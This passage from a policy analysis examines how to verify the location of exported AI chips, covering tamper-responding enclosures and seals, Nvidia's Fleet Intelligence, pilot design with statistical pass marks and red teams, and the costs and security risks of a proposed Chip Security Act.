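If someone with a laboratory could extract the secrets inside a chip, another approach is to make physical access leave a mark or destroy the key. The simplest device is a seal with a hard-to-copy pattern, placed across the joint of a server case. A tamper-responding enclosure surrounds the electronics with a fine mesh of wires. If someone drills through the mesh, a circuit detects the break and erases the key. A third design derives the key from the electrical properties of the enclosure, so any damage changes the key and the original can't be recovered.

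Seals and tamper-responding enclosures help with different parts of enforcement. Seals are mainly useful in audits because an inspector has to check them. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, a good seal would have been much harder to move or copy than the serial-number stickers on the replicas. A tamper-responding enclosure also works where nobody inspects it. Once it has erased the key, neither the chip nor an impostor can sign replies, so the chip becomes one of the unresponsive chips that officials need to ask about.

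The most developed proposal for AI hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, describes a design that combines a secure enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which monitors how the chip is used and can enforce rules about its use. The Institute for Progress's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that such protection has to start in the hardware, because there are many cheap ways to undermine software-only monitoring.

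A location mandate requires the enclosure but not most of the guarantee processor. The distinction matters to foreign customers, who might accept a tamper-responding case around a key but object to a processor that monitors their work. FlexHEG designer Dalrymple, known as davidad, says the device should also be trustworthy to its owner and should not help anyone violate the owner's confidentiality.

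FlexHEG is still mostly a design. Dalrymple divides the question of its feasibility into six problems and says they are not all completely solved. The proposal's technical volume, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), lists a tamper-evident enclosure first among its projects for future work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say that tamper-proof server enclosures still have to be designed and manufactured. They expect determined states to be able to get around hardware-based checks until there is substantial progress.

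At least one company, TamperSec, is trying to build the enclosure. It says its product prevents modifications as small as a nanometre, according to a recruitment post by Jonathan H. The post gives no test results, and TamperSec, where Happel works, would benefit from a mandate.

AI servers are also harder to enclose than the small security modules that banks use. An H100 can give off 700 watts of heat, and every coolant pipe and data cable needs an opening in the mesh. Most tamper-responding devices also need a battery to detect tampering when the power is off, and that battery would have to last through months of storage. If it ran down, the enclosure might lose its key as if someone had attacked it.

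### Updates, new hardware and lead times

Governments can introduce some of these features within months, but others have to wait for new products. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The other lead times below are rough judgements.

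| Feature | What has to change | Likely lead time | Could it cover chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry linking certificates to sales | Records | Months | Yes, if owners register them |
| Signed replies to landmark servers | Software, perhaps firmware | Months to a year | Yes, if owners install the update |
| Physical fingerprints | Software, plus a record for each chip | One to two years, mostly testing | Only if owners allow someone to record them |
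| Seals on server cases | Seals, trained inspectors and repair rules | About a year, including attack tests | Yes, from the first inspection |
| Tamper-responding server enclosure | New server parts | Up to two years to design and test, then production | Perhaps, by retrofitting |
| Better key protection inside the chip | A new chip design | Several years | No |

Scher and Thiergart's estimate is now two years old, and nobody has announced a finished product. The estimate could still be right, because it was for the work itself and few organisations have paid for that work. But the lack of a product suggests that legislators shouldn't assume the enclosure will exist by a particular date. In any case, the Act's limit on required hardware changes may prevent Commerce from requiring the last two features for now.

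Software features are quicker to introduce, but they don't improve the protection of the key already fused into an Nvidia chip. Baker and colleagues warn that some insecure chips may need replacing. A government that starts with software should therefore find out early how hard the existing key is to steal, because this determines whether new hardware is worth requiring.

### How other fields test tamper protection

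Seals have a poor record against competent attackers. To defeat a seal, an attacker has to open it and then restore or replace it without the inspector noticing. In the 1990s, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory led by Roger Johnston tested 94 kinds of seal, including electronic ones and some used for critical purposes, and defeated them all with quick, cheap, low-tech methods. Expensive seals were not reliably better than cheap ones. The team also found that small changes to the seal or the inspection procedure would often make it much more secure, so attack tests can help improve a product as well as show whether to reject it.

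The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a problem much like a chip inspector's, because it leaves seals and cameras for months in nuclear plants that belong to the states it is checking. Before its inspectors use a device routinely, the agency requires reliability tests and an independent assessment of how someone might defeat it. Its traditional metal seal has a unique pattern of scratches inside. Inspectors photograph the pattern before use, then remove the seal at the next visit and take it back to Vienna for comparison. Where nuclear material is hard to remeasure, the agency often uses two devices that are unlikely to fail in the same way. If a seal is broken, inspectors usually remeasure the material before drawing any conclusion about the operator.

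FIPS 140-3 is a certification scheme for cryptographic modules, the devices that store keys for banks and governments. Accredited laboratories test each module, and the American and Canadian governments review the results. The scheme has four levels. At Level 2, tampering must leave visible evidence. A Level 3 module must also erase its secrets if someone opens a cover or door, and a Level 4 module must detect penetration from any direction and withstand abnormal temperatures and voltages.

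Requiring an existing certificate would be simpler than inventing a new test, but a FIPS certificate covers only a particular version of the hardware and firmware. AI chips get frequent firmware updates, so the certified version could soon be out of date. The certificate may also not cover the weakest part of the system. In 2001 two Cambridge researchers, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, extracted keys from an IBM module whose hardware held the highest certificate available. They did this by exploiting the banking software that ran on the module, without opening its case.

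Smart card evaluators use a more informative measure. They score the time, expertise and equipment needed to discover an attack, and separately score what it takes to repeat the attack on another card. A smuggler with thousands of chips cares mostly about the second score.

### What a test for AI chips should include

The test should begin with a precise claim, such as "making a device without this chip pass the location check costs at least $20,000 per chip". A red team would then get several dozen chips, complete servers, technical documents and at least six months. Without the documents, testers would spend much of their time working out design details that a state-backed laboratory could get by other means. Their report should give each attack two scores, as smart card evaluators do, one for the effort of developing it and one for the effort of repeating it.

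Testers should attack the whole server, because a test confined to the AI chip could miss all of the attacks in the table above. They should try to read the server's memory traffic, load malicious firmware, disturb the chip's voltage to cause errors they can exploit, and open the chip's package. They should also try to pair a genuine attestation with the wrong computer, as Chuang and colleagues did.

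Officials should buy the chips at random from ordinary stock, because a manufacturer could prepare special samples. Even a random sample can't rule out later changes at the factory. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique protects chip production well enough, and proposes stricter assurance for the most critical chips, verified by neutral outside bodies. For AI chips, this could mean repeating a smaller version of the test on every new model and after every major firmware change.

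Seals need a test with inspectors as well as attackers. The testers would open and reseal some servers, leave others alone, and ask ordinary inspectors to identify which ones had been opened, under the time pressure of a real visit. Even if inspectors catch all 30 opened servers, the true miss rate could be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that upper limit below 1% takes about 300 catches without a miss.

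**Repairs and false signals.** Technicians open servers for routine repairs, such as replacing a fan, a memory module or a leaking coolant hose. Suppose a million chips abroad sit in 125,000 servers, technicians open 10% of the servers each year, and they fail to record 2% of those repairs properly. Inspectors would find 250 seals a year that were broken during improperly recorded repairs. If smugglers had tampered with another 50 servers, only one in six of the suspicious seals would have been broken by smugglers. Cutting the recording failures to 0.2% would raise this to two in three.

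Someone must also be authorised to reseal a server after a repair, and that person can cover up tampering. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the company's own people took part, so a manufacturer's repair staff can't be assumed to be trustworthy. A reasonable rule would give every new seal a number, require photographs before and after the repair, and have a separate organisation check a random sample. When a repairer replaces a chip, the registry should record both serial numbers, and the old chip should go back to the manufacturer or an inspector. Otherwise, someone could easily divert a working chip by recording it as replaced under warranty. The red team should also try to exploit the repair procedure.

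False signals are most harmful when the enclosure acts on them. Scher and Thiergart mention designs that destroy the chip when they detect tampering. At $36,000 to $50,000 a chip, one false signal could cost the owner of an eight-chip server roughly $290,000 to $400,000. Erasing the key would do less damage, but the owner would still need a trusted way to restore the server's identity, and a smuggler would try to use the same procedure.

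To measure the rate of false signals, testers should expose enclosed servers to ordinary conditions, including air freight, months in a warehouse, power cuts, overheating and routine repairs. If 300 servers go a year without a false signal, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% a year, or 1,250 servers in a fleet of 125,000. A trial of 3,000 servers with no false signal would lower that limit to about 125 servers a year. Officials might accept the smaller trial for an enclosure that only reports a problem, but they should require the larger one before letting an enclosure disable a customer's hardware.

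## Designing a pilot that can settle the question

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have announced a trial of location verification on exported AI chips. The White House's AI Action Plan recommended only that officials explore the idea. TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) noted that neither the plan nor the bills settled how the technology would work in practice or what it would cost. About two weeks after the plan was released, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described "discussion" of software or physical changes to chips. *U.S. explores location trackers for AI chips, official says* (Lee, Amin and Lun) reported that he had not personally talked to Nvidia or AMD about them. The closest thing to a public trial is the 16-chip testbed planned in Europe.

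Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already covers more than 100,000 processors. It is the largest deployment of anything resembling a location check, so a government should find out what results it has produced before designing a pilot.

### What Fleet Intelligence has shown so far

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service to help data centres keep their processors in working order and in use, and made it generally available in May 2026. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use it, so that Commerce Department auditors could check which chips they had and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The company has not announced when the requirement starts or which chip generations it covers (Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de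 IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026)).

The operator of a data centre installs a small program on each server. The program reads temperatures, errors and hardware details and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service, Fleet Intelligence, which displays the whole fleet on a dashboard. Once a day, the service also uses attestation to check that the chips are genuine and their firmware is unaltered. Nvidia offers this attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Owners can enrol the older H100 and H200, the chips in the Hao Global smuggling case, but the service doesn't verify them cryptographically, even though the H100 hardware is capable of it.

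For an audit, the operator can download an inventory of its servers. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* lists fields for country, city, coordinates, internet address, serial numbers and the result of the integrity check, among others. Nvidia can sign the file, and a valid signature proves that Nvidia's service produced it and that nobody has altered it since (Nvidia's *Reports*), but not that the coordinates are right. PC Guide, citing Reuters, describes the software's delay-based estimates as about as accurate as IP geolocation, which looks up an internet address in a database of likely places. Nvidia has not explained how it will verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

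The operator also has a lot of control over the agent. Nvidia's *Inventory* explains that the operator sets the label the agent supplies to assign a server to a site. Nvidia's *Usage* lists a single command that withdraws a server from the service. The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* describe an option, off by default, to remove machines automatically after they have been offline for a set period. Removed machines still appear in the inventory, so an auditor could ask about them. The notes also record a fix for a bug that produced duplicate serial numbers for the GB200, a Blackwell product.

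All this is reasonable in a maintenance tool, because its users want accurate reports about their own machines. A smuggler would want inaccurate reports and would control the server that runs the agent. The deployment on 100,000 processors therefore shows that the software can run at scale and that many customers will accept it, but not how often it would catch a customer who was trying to cheat. Nvidia also hasn't published error rates for honest customers.

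Representative Foster says Nvidia privately conceded that it could build the tracking, which also supports feasibility. Foster didn't ask why the company wasn't already doing it voluntarily, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm the conversation, according to Newsroom America. The remark mainly confirms what outsiders already believed, since Foster had told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed.

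A working product and a private admission are enough to treat the basic engineering as feasible, so a pilot needn't spend much time on it. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could show which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether the software would help against smuggling.

Nvidia could still help Commerce estimate within weeks how many false alarms to plan for. The dashboard charts the share of a customer's machines that have been online over the past ten days, so the company presumably has records of how often honest owners' servers go offline. Commerce should ask for those records by country, along with the number of sites and, once the new requirement starts, the number of customers who refuse to enrol. The estimate would be rough, because going offline isn't quite the same as missing a timed challenge and volunteers probably have better-run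 data centres than average.

### Two trials that government auditors examined

After the September 11 attacks, the United States began requiring port workers to carry biometric identity cards. The Department of Homeland Security wanted ports to check the cards with electronic readers, and it spent about $23 million testing readers at 17 sites between August 2008 and May 2011. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, judged the results too incomplete and unreliable to support either a report to Congress or a regulation (*Transportation Worker Identification Credential*, 2013).

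The sites volunteered, and each decided how much to test. One tested only one turnstile, though it had 22 entry points. The department set no performance standards, so no result could count as a failure, and it kept no clear record of how the gates had worked without card readers. Many readers didn't log why a card had failed, and some manufacturers were unwilling to change their logs, so testers couldn't tell whether the card, the reader or the worker was at fault. The sites also didn't record cases where someone was refused entry.

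GAO recommended an evaluation plan in November 2009, while the trial was running. The department agreed but never wrote one. It then told Congress that the cards and readers were a critical layer of port security, although the trial had collected no data on that point. GAO advised Congress to halt the regulation until the department assessed whether the cards made ports safer. The Coast Guard issued a final rule in 2016 anyway, and two years later Congress blocked it until the department delivered an assessment.

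A chip pilot could easily repeat the logging mistake. If the system records only "no reply", officials won't know whether the cause was a smuggler, a firewall or a broken server. Someone has to telephone the chip's owner after each missed check to find the cause and record it.

The department's trial of radiation detectors went better, even though the product failed. Trucks and cargo containers entering the United States pass through large detectors called portal monitors. The standard monitors can't distinguish nuclear material from granite or cat litter, which are slightly radioactive, so they raise many alarms for harmless cargo. The department planned to spend $2–3 billion on advanced monitors that could identify the source. Each advanced monitor would cost about $822,000 over its lifetime, compared with $308,000 for a standard one.

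Starting in fiscal year 2007, Congress barred full-scale purchases of the new radiation monitors until the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that they offered a "significant increase in operational effectiveness", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal Program*. In July 2008, the department defined that phrase using six criteria. One required the new monitors to send at least 80% fewer trucks for further inspection when the only radiation came from harmless natural material.

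Early tests in Nevada used biased methods that made the monitors look better than they were, according to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009). For the 2008 round, the department barred the manufacturers from helping to run the tests. Customs officers then tried the monitors at working ports and border crossings in early 2009. The new monitors flagged more trucks for inspection than the old ones, and the officers suspended the trial after about two weeks. For a second attempt, engineers raised the alarm thresholds, which cut referrals by about 70%. The monitors also sometimes failed to turn on or to keep running for a full day of testing. After a third attempt, the department cancelled the program in October 2011, according to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013).

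A 70% cut would have seemed like a success if nobody had set the 80% target in advance. Congress's condition worked because it withheld the money until the department met a standard, and because the department had to make that standard specific.

The criteria still had two weaknesses that a chip pilot should avoid. First, the monitors had to detect certain nuclear materials only slightly better than before, and only behind light shielding. GAO found that the assumption of light shielding was based on what existing detectors could sense, without any analysis of what smugglers could do. Second, the criteria compared the new monitors with the old ones in their current state, although better software might have improved the old ones cheaply. The equivalent mistakes for chips would be to test only the tricks that the software can already handle, and to compare tracking with BIS's current enforcement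 instead of a properly staffed inspection program.

### Writing the pass marks first

Before the pilot starts, Commerce should publish the options it will choose among when it has the results. It could require signals from every exported AI chip, require them only in countries where geography and networks suit the method, rely on inspections and random returns, or keep the present system. For each measurement, officials should write down which results would lead to which choice, because a finding only that the technology is promising wouldn't help them choose.

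The acceptable false alarm rate depends on how rare diversion is. If smugglers have diverted 10,000 of a million chips, or 1%, a mechanism with a 90% detection rate flags 9,000 of those 10,000. It also flags 9,900 chips that were not diverted if its false alarm rate is 1%, but only 990 if the rate is 0.1%.

Officials can work backwards from the quality of leads they need. Let *s* be the share of chips that smugglers have diverted, *d* the detection rate and *t* the share of flags that should be real. The highest acceptable false alarm rate is then:

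*d* × *s* / (1 − *s*) × (1 − *t*) / *t*

If officials want four in five leads to be real, the false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.23%. If smugglers have diverted only 0.1% of the chips, that limit falls to about 0.02%, which is much harder to meet and to test. Officials therefore need an estimate of diversion before they can set a sensible pass mark for the pilot.

The pass mark must also state the period over which false alarms are counted. If checks are monthly and errors are independent, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per check means that about 1.2% of chips that have not been diverted will trigger at least one false alarm in a year. That is nearly 12,000 chips in this example, more than the 9,000 diverted ones. Reminders and grouping flags by site would reduce the number, because one phone call about a firewall might clear 2,000 chips.

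The marks below are examples. Officials could defend others, as long as they do so before they see any results.

| Measurement | Example of a pass mark | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Honest chips still flagged after a reminder and a call | Below 0.2% over the whole pilot | Use signals only where connections are reliable |
| Test diversions flagged within 30 days | At least 80% | Redesign the checks or rely on inspections |
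| Cost of fooling the check for each additional chip | At least $20,000 | Don't clear chips on signals alone |
| Test diversions that officers confirm within 90 days | More than inspections confirm for the same money | Spend the money on inspectors |
| Chips in buildings that can connect to a landmark server | At least 90% | Plan for audits at many sites |

Engineers are more likely to leave out the row on confirmed diversions than any other. This row tests whether tracking adds to enforcement, because a flag that no one reads for a year has no value. Officers should handle the pilot's flags with the same staff and legal powers they would have under a real mandate.

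The pilot would have to meet stricter thresholds to justify a stricter requirement. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require advanced processors to verify a licence before they could connect. A false alarm under that bill could stop a paying customer's processor from working, so a false-alarm rate that is tolerable when alarms only generate leads would be far too high.

### How many chips, and in how many places

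If the mechanism falsely flags a share *r* of compliant chips, the chance of no false alarms in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives about 3/*n*. A pilot with no false alarms in 1,500 independent trials therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.2%.

However, a good product could easily fail a test that allows no false alarms. A mechanism with a true rate of 0.04%, a fifth of the limit, would raise at least one false alarm among 1,500 chips about 45% of the time. With 5,000 independent trials, officials could allow four false alarms and still show that the rate was below 0.2%. The same mechanism would then pass about 95% of the time, so the extra chips mainly protect honest manufacturers from failing by chance.

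Chips in the same building tend to pass or fail together because they usually share a firewall, an internet connection and a technical team, so they aren't independent trials. Suppose a pilot covers 100,000 chips in 50 data centres and raises no false alarms. If officials treated each chip as a separate trial, they would conclude that the false alarm rate was below 0.003%. But if every chip in a building always gives the same result, the pilot has run only 50 trials, and the rate could be as high as 6%.

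The truth is probably somewhere in between. Statisticians measure the similarity within a site with a correlation that runs from 0, when the chips are independent, to 1, when they always agree. The number of effective trials is approximately:

number of chips / (1 + (chips per site − 1) × correlation)

| Correlation within a site | 100,000 chips in 50 sites | 10,000 chips in 500 sites |
|---|---|---|
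| 0 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | about 4,800 | about 8,400 |
| 0.1 | about 500 | about 3,400 |
| 1 | 50 | 500 |

At a correlation of 0.1, the smaller pilot provides nearly seven times as much information as the larger one, with a tenth of the chips. The larger pilot couldn't meet the 0.2% threshold even with a perfect score. The published figure for Fleet Intelligence is a count of processors, not sites, so it is little help in estimating how many effective trials Nvidia has run.

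Five hundred suitable sites may be hard to find in the countries that matter, and sites that share an internet provider aren't fully independent either. If the pilot has to use fewer sites, officials should accept and report a wider margin of error rather than try to compensate by enrolling more chips in the same buildings. Running the checks for longer helps somewhat, because congestion and staff mistakes come and go, but a firewall that permanently blocks the checks will make every one fail however long the pilot lasts.

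### Choosing sites and planting diversions

BIS should select the sites itself, because a sample of volunteers would miss most of the difficult cases. Its rule of 19 November extended licence requirements for advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS could now draw buyers at random from the licence applications and make participation a condition of the licence. The rule has exceptions for certain US-related companies in most of those countries, so the sample would lean towards the less familiar customers that a pilot most needs.

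A simple random sample could still include too few of the hard sites. BIS should therefore set a minimum number for each type, such as:

- data centres close to the Chinese border, including some near Hanoi
- sites whose networks are congested, send traffic abroad or block outside messages
- recently founded companies and buyers supplied through several distributors
- owners of older chips that Fleet Intelligence can't authenticate

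Officials must weight the overall average to match the real mix of customers. Results from hard sites should also be reported separately, because an average could hide a useless result in Vietnam behind an excellent one in Singapore.

The pilot can measure the false alarm rate accurately only if the supposedly honest chips are where their owners claim. Auditors can check this with a fairly small random sample. If 2% of the chips are missing, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of including at least one of them, whether the fleet has ten thousand chips or a million.

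The auditors must choose serial numbers from sales records, because they can never find a missing chip by choosing from the machines in front of them. They should also draw the sample from the whole fleet. If all the missing chips belonged to one customer, a sample of 150 chips from three convenient buildings could easily miss them. A sample of 150 works well for detecting that chips are missing but gives only a rough estimate of how many. If exactly one of the 150 sampled chips is missing, the true share could be anywhere from well under 0.1% to about 3%.

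To measure the detection rate, the pilot's organisers need to stage diversions without telling the people running the checks. Most of these can be staged without moving hardware. For example, the organisers can register a server in Tokyo as though its licence restricted it to Malaysia, then see whether anyone notices. But some tests should involve real shipments, because the system also has to handle a server that goes offline in one country and reappears in another, or never reappears.

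The pilot could simulate a difficult border without sending chips to China, by treating Busan in South Korea as an allowed location and Fukuoka in Japan, a little over 200 kilometres away, as a forbidden one. The distances would be realistic, but both countries have much better networks than Vietnam, so the mechanism would look faster than it would be there. The organisers should also include some innocent cases that look suspicious, such as a server in a warehouse or a chip replaced during a repair, to find out whether officers can tell them from smuggling.

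If the mechanism misses no more than 13 of 100 separate test diversions, we can be 95% confident that it detects at least 80% of diversions. A mechanism that really detects 90% would pass this test about 88% of the time. The diversions have to be separate because moving 100 chips in a single shipment would amount to only one or two trials.

Officials should randomly assign some sites to surprise inspections and random return requests instead of location checks, plant the same kinds of diversion at both groups of sites, and give both groups equal budgets. If inspectors find as many of the planted diversions as the location checks do, Commerce can avoid changing the chips. If they find far fewer, the pilot will support tracking much more strongly than any comparison based on expert ratings could.

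### Adding an adversary and publishing the results

The planted diversions test how well the system handles ordinary dishonesty. The pilot also needs a red team to try attacks that only a skilled opponent would attempt. The team should be free to attack the chip's key, the landmark servers and the network, and to deceive the staff who answer calls from owners. Its members should earn a bonus for each method that works, and a larger one if they can repeat it cheaply on a second chip.

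The 3/*n* rule doesn't suit red-team tests because it assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure, whereas attackers learn from each attempt and choose the weakest point. If twenty attacks fail but the next one works and anyone can repeat it for $200 a chip, the defence has failed the test, even though it stopped 95% of the attacks. The red team's main result should therefore be the cost per chip of a successful attack.

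Engineers should be able to repair flaws during the pilot, but earlier results may no longer apply to the repaired mechanism. For example, raising a portal monitor's alarm threshold to reduce innocent alarms can also make it less sensitive to real threats. After any change to the timing limits or the follow-up rules, the organisers should measure both the detection rate and the false alarm rate again.

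The pilot also needs publication rules agreed in advance. In the port trial, confidentiality agreements with manufacturers prevented the government from sharing laboratory results even with the sites that were choosing readers. The protocol for a chip pilot should commit Commerce to publish the number of sites, every missed check and its cause, the test diversions that the system missed, and the cost of each successful attack. Commerce can withhold instructions for an attack while engineers work on a repair, but congressional committees should receive the full report. Customers' names and exact addresses can also stay confidential, because the public needs only the country and the type of site.

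### Who should run it

No single organisation has the authority, skill and independence to run the whole pilot, so the sensible approach is to divide the work.

BIS has the legal power to attach conditions to licences, authorise the test shipments and follow up suspicious cases, and it will have to enforce any eventual rule. But it has very few officers abroad, and it would be judging a program that might bring it more money and staff. It should state the decision the pilot will inform, choose the sites and respond to flagged cases, but someone else should score the results.

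NIST, the US government's standards body, is the best candidate to run the pilot. It has tested face recognition software for more than two decades by running companies' products on images the companies haven't seen and publishing each company's results by name. It could write the protocol, keep the list of planted diversions secret and hire the red team. NIST is usually slow, so Congress or the Commerce Secretary would need to give it a deadline.

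Chipmakers have to take part because they control the firmware and have the production records. Nvidia could also provide a network of servers that are already enrolled. But chipmakers shouldn't choose the sites, see the list of diversions or decide which false alarms to exclude. The history of the portal monitors is a good reason to keep chipmakers out of running the tests day to day.

Accredited auditors could visit more countries than BIS, and some already know how to check data centres. The main risk is that companies normally choose and pay their own auditors, who may then be lenient to keep the client. In the pilot, BIS should assign auditors to sites at random and pay them from a common fund. It should also send a second team to repeat some of the visits without warning the first.

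BIS and NIST both answer to the Commerce secretary, so GAO should review the protocol before the pilot begins and the data after it ends. GAO's warning about the port trial came early enough to be useful, but the department running the trial was free to ignore it. Congress could require Commerce to answer GAO's objections in writing before enrolling the first site.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives Commerce a year from enactment, which is tight but possible. NIST could write the protocol in the first two months while BIS collects Nvidia's existing data. The red team could start work in the third month, and the location checks could run from the fifth month through the tenth, leaving two months for analysis and publication.

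Schedules like this tend to slip. The port trial ran for almost three years, and the portal monitor tests, which the department had planned to finish in September 2008, ended in November 2010. In the earlier example with invented figures, a three-year pilot was worth less than an immediate mandate. Commerce should therefore set a final date for its decision when it publishes the pass marks, and decide on that date with whatever results it has. If results are missing because a manufacturer delivered hardware or data late, Commerce shouldn't count their absence in the manufacturer's favour.

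## Counting the costs of deploying too early and too late

If Commerce has to decide on a fixed date with incomplete results, it could impose a mechanism that doesn't work or fail to adopt an effective one. Researchers have estimated what the equipment for a mandate would cost, but estimates of the larger costs of both mistakes are mostly guesswork.

### Servers, software and staff

IAPS gave the lowest estimate, less than $1 million to set up and maintain a software-only system for several years. Avellar and Grunewald cite the same researchers, Brass and Aarne, for a higher estimate of under $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. That totals about $13 million to $63 million over five years.

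The size of the network probably explains much of the gap. AI Frontiers describes a system with fewer than 500 landmark servers, which an operator could rent. With 500 servers, the annual range is $5,000 to $25,000 per server, which is plausible for a rented machine and a share of someone's time. The cost would rise if officials required matching results from two or three independently run servers before clearing a chip, or if they needed servers beside the chips, as in Hanoi. Three separate networks at the top price would cost $37.5 million a year. The firmware estimate, however, may now be too high for Nvidia, which has already built much of the software.

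Even at $12.5 million a year, location verification for a million chips abroad would cost only $12.50 per chip, and each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", and its companion analysis compares delay-based checks with physical inspections. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. In every scenario, delay-based checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections.

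That makes delay-based checks the more cost-effective method, though not necessarily the cheapest. For example, a $20 million system that finds 10,000 diverted chips costs $2,000 per chip found, while $2 million of inspections that find 500 cost $4,000 per chip. The system is more cost-effective even though its total cost is ten times as high. Running millions of scenarios protects the result against one badly chosen input, but not against an error that all the scenarios share. If the model understates how easily smugglers can reuse a stolen key, for example, it will overstate the value of the checks every time. CSET recommends a delay-based system with a small number of physical inspections, so the practical choice is how to divide the money between them.

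Besides servers and firmware, the direct cost includes visits to sites that fail their checks and the time customers spend keeping the system working. Suppose a million chips sit abroad in 125,000 servers. If 2% of the chips still have unexplained failures after reminders and calls, and those chips are in groups of 50, inspectors have 400 visits to make. At $10,000 a visit, that is $4 million a year. If each server takes an hour of a technician's time a year, at $100 an hour, customers spend $12.5 million, as much as the most expensive landmark network. These numbers are invented, but a pilot could easily supply real ones.

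### What the budget office did and didn't count

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, assessed the version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March. Its estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), published on 1 May, puts the cost to BIS at $12 million over 2026 to 2031. CBO expects the work to require ten full-time employees at an average of $240,000 each, or $2.4 million a year in total. They would finish the regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write reports to Congress.

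CBO's list of tasks doesn't include running landmark servers or visiting suspicious data centres. CBO may be right to leave them out, because the bill lets Commerce make exporters do much of this work. But a government that wanted its own officers to follow up every flag would need a larger budget.

CBO didn't estimate what licence conditions would cost industry. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act requires it to report the costs a bill imposes on private companies, but exporters already need a licence for these chips, and there is no legal presumption that BIS will grant one. CBO therefore doesn't treat a new licence condition as a mandate, however much it costs to meet.

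The front page of the estimate lists a private-sector mandate that falls under the legal threshold of $214 million a year. This mandate would require companies that make, sell or transfer advanced chips without needing a licence to give Commerce information on request. That is a much smaller duty than adding the chip security mechanisms, so the listing doesn't show that the mechanisms themselves would cost industry less than $214 million.

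CBO also expects BIS to deny more licences under the bill, but it considers only the effect on penalties and federal revenue. The effect on sales could be far larger. At $36,000 to $50,000 a chip, refusing one order for 10,000 chips would block $360 million to $500 million in sales. The seller might find another buyer, and some refusals would stop smugglers, which is the bill's purpose. Still, a few mistaken refusals could cost more than all the servers.

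The costs of the largest landmark network, CBO's staffing estimate and the two invented figures add up to about $31 million a year. If the system detected 10,000 diverted chips a year, each would cost about $3,100 to find. If it detected only 500, each would cost about $63,000, which is more than the price of the chip. Officials might pay even that to keep a chip out of a weapons laboratory, but the system's value depends more on the detection rate than on the price of the servers.

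### New weaknesses in customers' systems

Any software that reports to an outside server gives attackers another possible way in. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that the Chip Security Act would create an "attack surface" and that moving it through a defence bill has inhibited debate.

The risk depends on the mechanism. An audit adds almost nothing for a hacker to attack. A delay-based check could expose customers in three places: the program on their servers, the landmark servers that contact it, and the registry of who owns which chip. A flaw in the program could let an intruder into the customer's machines. The registry doesn't hold the data on those machines, but a foreign intelligence service that obtained it would learn where much of the world's AI computing power is.

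Critics compare the proposal with the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that gave law enforcement a built-in way to read users' messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a location check decrypts nothing and that the bill's text forbids backdoors. The group is right that the two devices have different purposes. Signing a random number, as a chip does in a location check, doesn't reveal what its owner is computing.

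But the Clipper Chip also had an unintended flaw. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could block the government's access while still using the encryption. A more recent precedent is worse for the bill's supporters. In 2024, US officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies and copied information held for court-ordered surveillance. The law required the companies to be able to carry out this surveillance, and a foreign government took advantage of that capability. A location check would hold much less valuable information than a wiretap system, but the same kind of attacker would be interested in it.

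Security specialists cited by TRT World say that engineers can build location verification without compromising the chip or the customer's confidentiality. That seems correct for a narrow design, in which the program can only pass on a signed number and the owner can inspect its code. The claim is less reassuring for software that also collects temperatures, errors and inventory, or that can update itself remotely. The red team in a pilot should therefore try both to fool the mechanism and to break into a customer's system through it, because a mechanism could pass every test against smugglers and still be unsafe for honest customers.

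### Customers wrongly suspected

A false alarm costs little if it leads to a phone call while the chips keep running, but it becomes expensive if someone delays a delivery. A chip that costs $36,000 to $50,000 and lasts five years loses about $20 to $27 in value a day. If a false alarm delays 2,000 chips by a month, the buyer loses roughly $1.2 million to $1.6 million in computing time it has already paid for, not counting any customers who go elsewhere.

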